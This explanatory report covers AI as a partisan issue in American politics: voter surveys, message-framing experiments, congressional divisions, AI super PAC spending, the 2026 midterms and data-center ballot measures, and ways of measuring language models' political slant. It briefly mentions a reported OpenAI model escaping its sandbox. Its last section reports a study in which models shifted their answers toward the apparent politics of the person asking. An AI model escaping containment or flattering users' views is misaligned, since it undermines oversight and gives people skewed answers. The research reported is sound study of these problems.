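Politicians can also divide voters over AI by telling them who will gain and who will lose from it. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues argue in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that the public's beliefs about this are already divided enough for politicians to use. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on the economy. YouGov ran the survey in November 2023, asking whether AI would help workers or replace them, raise or lower wages, and increase or reduce hiring (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*).

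The researchers then used latent class analysis, a method that sorts people by patterns in their answers, and found four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, while "Substituters" expect it to replace them. "Skeptics" doubt its promised effects or have no firm view, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, Substituters favor policies such as taxes on automation and limits on immigration, while Complementers favor retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay workers lose when they have to take a worse job.

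These beliefs also predicted how people vote, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily turn them into party conflict. For example, a politician might tell Substituters that the other party is letting companies replace them. But the survey did not test such messages. It measured people's beliefs and politics at one time, so it can't show whether their beliefs affected their votes or their party loyalties shaped their beliefs. Neither party is an obvious match for all the policies Substituters favor, since Republicans are usually keener to limit immigration and Democrats to tax companies.

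Politicians may also misjudge what voters believe. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. A politician who assumed that voters shared her expectations could make campaign promises that don't match their concerns.

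*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages about AI in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Randomly chosen respondents read a statement by an invented politician about AI and automation, and the rest read none. An optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, a pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two.

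Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7 points, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0.

But they did not make people more willing to act. Everyone could choose from three petitions, and 45% of people who had read no statement were willing to sign one. That share was 3.0 percentage points lower among those who read the optimistic statement and 3.5 points lower among those who read the balanced one. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org, and the balanced petition received 52% of these signatures.

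Battiston and colleagues also report that the statements reduced polarization, meaning that people chose the balanced petition more often relative to the optimistic and pessimistic ones. This differs from narrowing a partisan gap. The statements mostly weakened people's earlier expectations, as when a pessimist read good news about AI, and their effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. The researchers suggest that parties have little to gain from strong positions on AI when public opinion is so moderate.

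That conclusion may not hold once the parties take opposite sides. The experiment randomly assigned the statement each person read, but voters hear more from politicians they already support. If Democrats heard only the pessimistic statement and Republicans only the optimistic one, and each had its average effect, two groups that began with the same views would end up 9.3 points apart (6.7 + 2.6). The gap would be smaller if people mostly heard what they already believed. It could be larger if the speaker were a party leader they trusted, which the experiment did not test.

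The effects on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later. A real campaign would repeat its message and its opponents would reply, so we can probably learn little about either side's lasting influence from a single statement. But the experiment weakens the claim that AI is easy to exploit. Battiston and colleagues also cite earlier research by Borwein's team, in which promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring.

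### Framing AI risk for both parties

Framing means choosing which part of an issue to emphasize. Before the survey described above, Schiff and Schiff tested it on legislators in an experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank.

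LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that legislators of both parties found arguments about ethical harm as engaging as arguments about economic competition. Because the experiment was randomized and covered many offices, it is good evidence of what gets legislators' attention, but legislators can respond to an email without committing to anything. The Illinois and Colorado votes show that Republicans may still object when a bill turns an ethical concern into a duty for businesses.

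The research firm Engagious tried to find a warning about AI that would appeal to both conservative and liberal voters. It tested messages on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down to rate each message as they heard it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of arguments for safety rules worked with all four groups. The sequence begins with current problems such as job losses, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then covers an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and finally possible catastrophes.

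These were focus groups, not a randomized experiment, and no similar group heard the arguments in another order. They therefore can't show whether the order mattered, though the sequence sounds sensible. People may also like a message in a focus group but reject it when they hear it from the other party.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports starting with familiar harms. In a test with 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. However, the most motivating message is not necessarily the least partisan. Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about jobs already follow party lines. A campaign that wants to keep both parties' support would need to compare each message's effect on Democrats and Republicans, as well as measure its average effect.

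### Correcting beliefs about the other party

Another way to prevent a split is to show people that the other party is less extreme than they think. This misperception, which researchers call false polarization, can make compromise look hopeless even when most voters agree. According to *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), a study of how charts could correct such beliefs, earlier experiments told people how many supporters of the other party actually held a view. These corrections made people's estimates more accurate but did not always change their own attitudes.

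Recent experiments have used AI chatbots to make similar corrections, though not on AI policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that represented a typical supporter of the other party, and the researchers measured beliefs about six environmental questions. Afterwards, people had more accurate beliefs about the other party and felt warmer toward it. Those whose beliefs improved most also tended to warm the most. People were also much less reluctant to talk with the chatbot than with a real member of the other party.

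*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a speaker's party from that of the speaker's opinion. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue from a list and explained their position to a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers assigned both features at random and compared each combination with a chatbot that supported the person's own party and agreed with them.

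The largest change came when a chatbot from the other party agreed with the person. Affective polarization, measured here as the difference in warmth toward the two parties, fell by about 11% of its starting level. The distance people saw between the parties on their chosen issue fell by about 19%. A chatbot from the person's own party that disagreed also reduced both measures, by about 7% and 9%, partly because people felt less warmly toward their own party.

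These conversations did not change people's own positions, and nearly all the effects had disappeared in a second survey of 1,627 participants at least four weeks later. The results offer some reason to recruit sponsors from both parties for an AI bill, since voters would then see someone from the other party agreeing with them. But feeling warmer toward the other party for a few weeks may not lead anyone to support a bill, and neither experiment measured support for AI legislation.

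Corrections may also work differently on AI because many people don't have a clear idea of where the parties stand. In a 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought she would have done about the same, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. Many people may therefore have no false belief about the parties' AI policies to correct, and telling them where party leaders stand could give them their first party cue on the issue.

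Information about voters carries less of that risk, because Democratic and Republican voters agree on many safety rules. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that large majorities in both parties want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and then ask everyone about a bill that requires one. Another version could add party leaders' positions, to see whether people still support the bill when their own leaders oppose it.

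## How party leaders, money and the 2026 election shaped the AI divide

Voters take many of their cues on new issues from politicians, who are further apart on AI than voters are. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, and all 24 supported its 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington. By mid-2026 members of Congress were divided over AI mostly along party lines. Members of each party also disagreed with one another about AI, and in the 2026 elections groups on both sides of the regulation debate spent money to support candidates from both parties.

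### How Congress divides over AI

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements on AI and the bills they had proposed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive toward AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view. She classed the rest as mixed, a group that included a larger share of Democrats than of Republicans.

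The share of critics was about 45 points higher among Democratic members than among Republican members. Among voters, the gap was only 6 points when Pew asked in February whether AI would be bad for society. The first gap is based on a journalist's judgment and the second on a poll question, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them is very large.

Mathur usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made skeptical remarks about AI, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to help AI grow. Her example of a positive stance is an article by Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, in favor of easier permits for AI infrastructure.

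Part of the partisan divide comes from how these criteria define the categories. A Democrat who expects AI to cure diseases but wants companies to test it before release could count as critical. Democrats generally favor more regulation of business than Republicans do, so the parties would look divided over AI even if their members had the same hopes and fears about it.

Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her label. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and she changed some labels as a result. Her first version put about 92 of the database's 134 Democrats (69%) in the critical group. The final version had a dozen fewer, about 80 (60%).

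It is hard to say which version is more accurate. Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a roundtable that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email he sent a statement that also praised AI's "exciting" innovation, and she moved him to the mixed group. The statement may describe his views better than that one remark did, but with an election approaching, his staff had reason to avoid a label that sounded hostile to technology. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive about AI.

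Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". Her database covers fewer than half of the 535 members of Congress, because she found too little material on the others. Members who have said nothing about AI probably have weaker views on it, so Congress as a whole may be less divided than the members she covered. Members can still agree on narrow measures. For example, the House voted 409 to 2 for a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

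President Trump is one likely reason for the change since 2024. Lawmakers from both parties have described his influence on the issue. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term had set Congress back. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, described the president as the strongest voice on why America has to lead in AI.

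### Divisions among Republicans

Most of the Republicans who replied to Mathur wanted light rules. "The less government is involved in this, the better," wrote Representative Tom McClintock of California. Others wanted the United States to excel at AI to keep pace with China. None of those she talked to opposed all regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, has also argued for a light national standard to replace differing state laws.

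Trump has sent mixed signals. In September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also dismissed warnings about AI as a "SICK conspiracy" (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology and that US documents would call it "super intelligence" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). By October he was calling anyone who said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", though his order on the new name applies only to federal agencies (Stanciuc, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*, 2026).

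Yet Trump has taken some steps on safety. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In late September he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Days later he hosted executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, who agreed to voluntary standards that included independent audits (Slashdot, *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards*, 2026).

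Trump's most recent remarks are just as hard to classify. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence, "It may be too super" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

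Trump's position is fairly consistent if he objects mainly to binding rules and prefers voluntary standards and deals between presidents. But a Republican who follows the news casually could conclude either that the danger is a hoax or that it is serious enough to need an agreement with China. In mid-September, 30% of Republicans were already unsure whether Trump put safety or innovation first, and he has done little since then to clarify his priority.

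The new name could also make polls harder to interpret. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than people. If Republicans start to use the word as Trump does, for AI of any kind, they may think a question about banning superintelligence is about banning ChatGPT. A partisan gap on that question could then come partly from different understandings of the word.

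The best-known Republican critics of AI have different objections. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the Republicans who had expressed concern about the rapid spread of data centers and their possible effect on electricity rates. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who now hosts a popular podcast, signed a public statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

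These critics have few allies in Congress. Mathur's database has 118 Republicans, so "less than 15 percent" means at most 17 critics. They may still influence voters by keeping criticism of AI from looking like a left-wing cause.

### Divisions among Democrats

Most of the Democrats Mathur interviewed said they wanted guardrails to protect consumers without holding technology companies back. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies go further. Sanders sponsored a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers, though he has also said AI isn't inherently bad and what matters is who controls it. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for senator in Michigan, is closer to Bannon on superintelligence than to many in his own party. He wanted to ban it and to create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, according to Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*.

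The Democratic Party has several reasons to turn against the AI industry. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that AI can look like an attack on organized labor, that data centers may contribute to climate change, and that technology companies have publicly aligned themselves with Trump. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine said that members of Congress can't just say they are "pro-business" when their constituents are losing their jobs.

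Democrats also have reasons for caution. Some, like Republicans, worry about falling behind China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that AI donors' heavy spending on the election "obviously affects members of Congress". The complaints about Mathur's labels suggest that many Democrats want to support regulation without becoming the party that opposes AI.

### Which party voters trust on AI

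Political scientists use the term "issue ownership" for the public's habit of trusting one party more than the other on an issue. A party that owns an issue gains when voters think about that issue, so the party has a reason to keep raising it. Polls don't yet show that either party owns AI.

In the NBC News poll that ended on March 3, 2026, 20% of registered voters thought Republicans were better on AI and 19% thought Democrats were, according to The Washington Times. Another 57% favored neither party, with 33% finding both inadequate and 24% seeing little difference between them.

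The Republican lead of 1 point means nothing statistically. Because the same 1,000 people chose between the parties, its margin of error needs a different formula from the one for two separate samples:

margin = 1.96 × √[ (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n ]

1.96 × √[ (0.20 + 0.19 − 0.01²)/1,000 ] = 0.039

The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 3-point Democratic lead to a 5-point Republican one, even before weighting.

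In September, a Rasmussen Reports survey of 1,074 likely voters found a "significant advantage" for Democrats on AI, while a New York Times/Siena poll found an edge for Republicans. Rasmussen is popular with conservatives, so a bias toward Republicans can't explain its result.

Some of the disagreement might come from differences in the answer choices. If a pollster doesn't let people say "neither" or "no difference", those without a view on AI have to pick a party, and most will probably pick the one they already prefer. The result then mostly reflects how popular the parties are. Around the time of its AI poll, Rasmussen's forecast for the midterm congressional elections had Democrats 8 points ahead, so a Democratic lead of about 8 points on AI would be weak evidence of people's views on AI. To show that a party owns the issue, pollsters would need to find that its lead on AI was larger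 than its general lead and lasted when the party became less popular.

### The AI super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of these super PACs belonged to one of two networks.

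Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First network $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections.

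Both networks have one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Sledge traces this approach to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish opponents. Supporting both parties makes sense for a group that cares about one issue, since either party may control Congress after the next election. It also gives both networks a reason to keep AI from becoming purely partisan, although they want opposite laws.

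The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for Congress in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was a candidate. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries.

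Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The district was therefore likely to elect a supporter of regulation either way, though Leading the Future could still call Bores's defeat a victory. The effect of its attacks on the result is unclear, since Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The $8 million spent against Bores may still deter legislators in other states from writing AI bills, but election results would not show that effect.

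After the primaries the networks became much more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who thinks they had realized how unpopular AI had become. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

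Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, but so did many other Republicans in a strong year for Democrats. Curi reports that most of the networks' television and digital ads didn't mention AI, so these results are poor evidence of what voters think about regulation. They do suggest that AI money cannot overcome a national swing against a candidate's party.

Other groups tried to make AI itself a campaign issue. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran ads against both Republicans and Democrats over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked only Republicans.

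Elon Musk gave more than $400 million, over five times the total for the AI super PACs, and some of it helped Republican Senate candidates in Ohio and Michigan. In September he had joined Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in asking the industry to slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Musk was therefore paying to elect allies of a president who had just rejected that request, so a donor's choice of party can be a poor guide to what he wants done about AI.

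### The November results

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had held for long periods. All three states are hubs of data-center construction, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the winners had taken hard lines against the facilities. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt construction until the state passed a law on data centers' effects on water, electricity, air and property rights.

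Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centers and other developments.

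The 40 wins out of 41 probably overstate opposition in the country as a whole. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois, together more than two-thirds of the total. Measures are also most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already worried about a project.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. Local vote totals alone can't prove this, because a ban can pass in a Republican town without the support of most Republicans. Suppose a town's voters are 70% Republican and 30% Democratic, every Democrat votes for a ban, and it passes with 60% of the vote. Republicans cast half of the votes for the ban, so only about 43% of them (30 out of 70) supported it.

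Exit polls, which survey individual voters, provide better evidence for Persily's view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their community. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 43% of Republicans wanted to limit data center construction. The two results are compatible because a person can accept data centers in general but not want to live near one.

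Republican voters reached this view even though Trump disagreed. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, called him "perhaps the industry's biggest booster". People may need party cues less when they can judge an issue from their own electricity bill or the noise of a nearby data center. They can't judge that way whether a new AI model might escape human control, so Trump's opinion could influence Republicans more on AI safety than it has on data centers.

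### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls appear to differ widely on whether AI affected the election. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters considered AI data centers the country's most important issue. But over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote.

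| Poll (2026) | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's votes | 1% AI |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Navigator Research, October | Top five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% AI |
| CBS News exit polls, November | Whether data centers were a major factor in the vote | Over 50% |

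More voters cite AI or data centers when polls let them name more issues. A voter who cares most about the cost of living will not put AI first, but she may blame data centers for her electricity bill and call them a major factor when a pollster brings them up. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument about the NBC poll, in which the cost of living was the most common top concern. The exit-poll question probably exaggerates how much the issue mattered, though, because voters can call many issues a major factor.

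CBS News also reports that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. That alone doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. Suppose equal numbers of people vote for each party, and 85% of Democratic voters and 65% of Republican voters oppose a local data center. Democratic voters would then make up 57% of the opponents (85 out of 150) even if nobody had thought about data centers when voting.

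Accounts of the campaigns also conflict. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) describes skepticism about AI as a winning strategy in swing districts. Democrats defeated Republican incumbents in such districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania after ads attacked the incumbents for voting in 2025 to block state AI laws. But Democrats won in many places that year, and some of these challengers would probably have won with ads about prices instead.

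Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to set them apart. Mills gives some support for this. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost anyway and Shapiro won. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case the ads could have helped candidates who were already behind.

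### Data centers and AI safety

The election is much weaker evidence of voters' views on AI safety than of their views on data centers. Residents mostly complained about electricity prices, water, noise and land. A town that bans a data center doesn't require anyone to test an AI model, and the company can build elsewhere. Someone can also want strict tests for AI and welcome a data center for the tax revenue. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for wider debates about the future, including anger at billionaires and inequality. Mamo similarly said the voters he heard from "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" about AI.

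Still, fear of AI itself may have contributed. Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, criticized technology leaders for warning that AI "risks human extinction" while continuing to build it. Supporters of AI safety rules will also have more allies in the new Congress, including Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota, Democrats who had won or were about to win when Curi reported the results. None of this shows how many people voted for safety rules, because the candidates also ran on other issues. An exit poll could have measured this with separate questions about data centers, jobs and the loss of human control.

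The overlap between AI safety and opposition to data centers could also make safety more partisan. If Democrats decide that opposing data centers won them the election, they may present testing rules and construction bans as one program. Republicans who want both an off switch for dangerous AI and more data centers would then have to support a Democratic cause to get the off switch. Sponsors could avoid this by putting safety rules and data center limits in separate bills.

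## How the political slant of language models is measured and perceived

A chatbot can itself become a partisan issue if people believe it favors one side. Researchers have usually found that language models lean left by American standards, but how far depends heavily on the test. They give models political questionnaires, compare the models' answers with polls of each party's supporters, or ask people to judge what the models write, which is the only one of the three methods that measures perceived slant.

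### Political questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It produces two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian). Most models score left and libertarian.

The quiz's scoring formula is secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Each economic statement therefore counts for more than twice as much as a social one, and changing a few answers can move a model's score a long way.

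They then gave the test to eight models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, using 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details for each model. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected the scores. Many earlier studies used a single version of the instructions, so their scores may partly reflect that choice.

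A score near the center is especially hard to interpret. In this design, a model that answered at random would average out to the center, and so would one that always chose the first option, because the researchers varied the order of the options. The smallest models scored close to the center, but that may only mean that the statements had little effect on their answers.

The quiz also has more right-leaning statements than left-leaning ones. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 and 20, with six that were neither. They scored answers from −2 (left) to +2 (right), so a model that mildly agreed with everything would get:

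(36 − 20)/62 = +0.26

Models, like people, tend to agree with statements. This flaw pushes their scores to the right, so it can't explain why they score on the left.

### Comparing answers with polls of each party

In a political quiz, the author decides which answers count as left-wing. Researchers can avoid this by comparing a model's answers with those that Democrats and Republicans gave to the same questions in a poll.

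Törnberg and Schimmel measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of answers would have to move to match another. Suppose a question has three answers in order: "too little", "about right" and "too much". Democrats split 60%, 30% and 10%, Republicans split 20%, 30% and 50%, and a model answers "too little". To match the model, 30% of Democrats would have to move one step and 10% would have to move two. The distances are:

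Democrats: 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.5

Republicans: 0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 2 = 1.3

The model is closer to the Democrats. Dividing by the largest possible distance, here two steps, makes questions with different numbers of answers comparable.

In April 2026, researchers tested six models from five companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,540 questions from Pew surveys. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57% to 63% of all questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

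The lower shares are less informative than they look, because a model counts as closer to Democrats even when it is almost equally distant from both parties, as often happens on questions where the parties hardly differ. The polls also date from 2017 to 2021, and the parties have since changed positions on some issues.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with the 60,000 voters in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. It used principal component analysis to reduce answers to 46 policy questions to one scale, on which strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored on the Democratic side of zero. But the scale captured only 32% of the variation in answers, so two models with the same score could give very different answers. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also concluded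 that a single left–right axis is not enough.

### Asking people to judge real answers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge answers that models wrote in ordinary prose, rather than the models' responses to questionnaires, which few people use a chatbot to fill in. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, about 18 per person, on the answers of 24 models to questions on 30 political topics. Respondents compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them.

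*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One of the 30 questions was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba favored abolition because "human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Respondents saw its answer as left-leaning.

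Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats perceived a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Average ratings of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second for left-leaning slant, although Musk has often attacked "woke" AI. When the researchers repeated the study with models available in late summer 2025, people judged xAI's Grok the furthest left of all, as Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*. Gemini was the only major model that people did not rate as noticeably left-leaning. Democratic respondents saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models shown. Musk's politics could not have influenced these ratings because the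 answers were anonymous, but ordinary users know who owns Grok and may see it differently.

Hall describes scoring models by asking people whether an answer is slanted, and in which direction, then averaging the replies. Suppose ten people compare two answers, with "left" counted as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "right" as +1. If six call the first answer left-leaning, three call it unslanted and one calls it right-leaning, its score is (−6 + 1)/10 = −0.5. If two call the second left-leaning, seven call it unslanted and one calls it right-leaning, its score is −0.1. Averaging a model's scores across topics gives its overall slant. A score of zero can mean that everyone found the answers fair or that equal numbers saw opposite slants.

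Researchers can also score models when people say only which of two answers leans further left. A standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) used to rank federal agencies from liberal to conservative. It gives each item a score, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people will pick one over the other:

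ln[ P/(1 − P) ] = score of A − score of B

Here P is the share of people who say A leans further left. Suppose 75 of 100 people say model A leans further left than model B (odds of 3 to 1), and 60 of 100 say B leans further left than C (odds of 1.5 to 1). If C's score is set at 0, B's is ln 1.5, or 0.41, and A's is ln (3 × 1.5), or 1.50. The odds between A and C should then be 4.5 to 1, so about 82 of 100 people should say A leans further left than C. With real data, researchers choose the scores that best fit all the comparisons together.

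These scores show only how models compare with one another. All three could lean right, with A leaning the least. To find out whether a model is slanted at all, researchers also have to ask people directly, as Westwood and his colleagues did.

Surveys this large are expensive, and researchers can't repeat them as fast as companies release new models. AI companies therefore use language models to judge political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that the company found 30% less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts to check whether models treat both political sides equally. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96% for Grok 4, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for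 GPT-5.

Hall objects that companies should not grade their own products, and that AI judges often disagree with the public about what is slanted. The first objection is weaker for Anthropic's results, which put two competitors slightly ahead of Claude. The second is more serious. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* acknowledges that GPT-5, used as a second judge, sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning, so an AI judge may rate text as slanted when most readers would not.

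### How answers change with the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel also tested whether a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. They used the 500 Pew questions with the widest partisan gaps and two political quizzes. Sometimes they added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," without changing the questions or possible answers. The whole study collected 30,990 responses.

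When the asker gave no introduction, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions. When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, that fell to 14% to 43%, so every model was closer to Republicans on most questions. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85% to 93%. On average, the Wasserstein distances changed about eight times as much for the conservative Republican as for the progressive Democrat, partly because models already close to Democrats had little room to move further left.

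The researchers also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. Even when the asker gave no introduction, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the asker introduced themselves as a progressive Democrat. When asked who was likely to be asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses.

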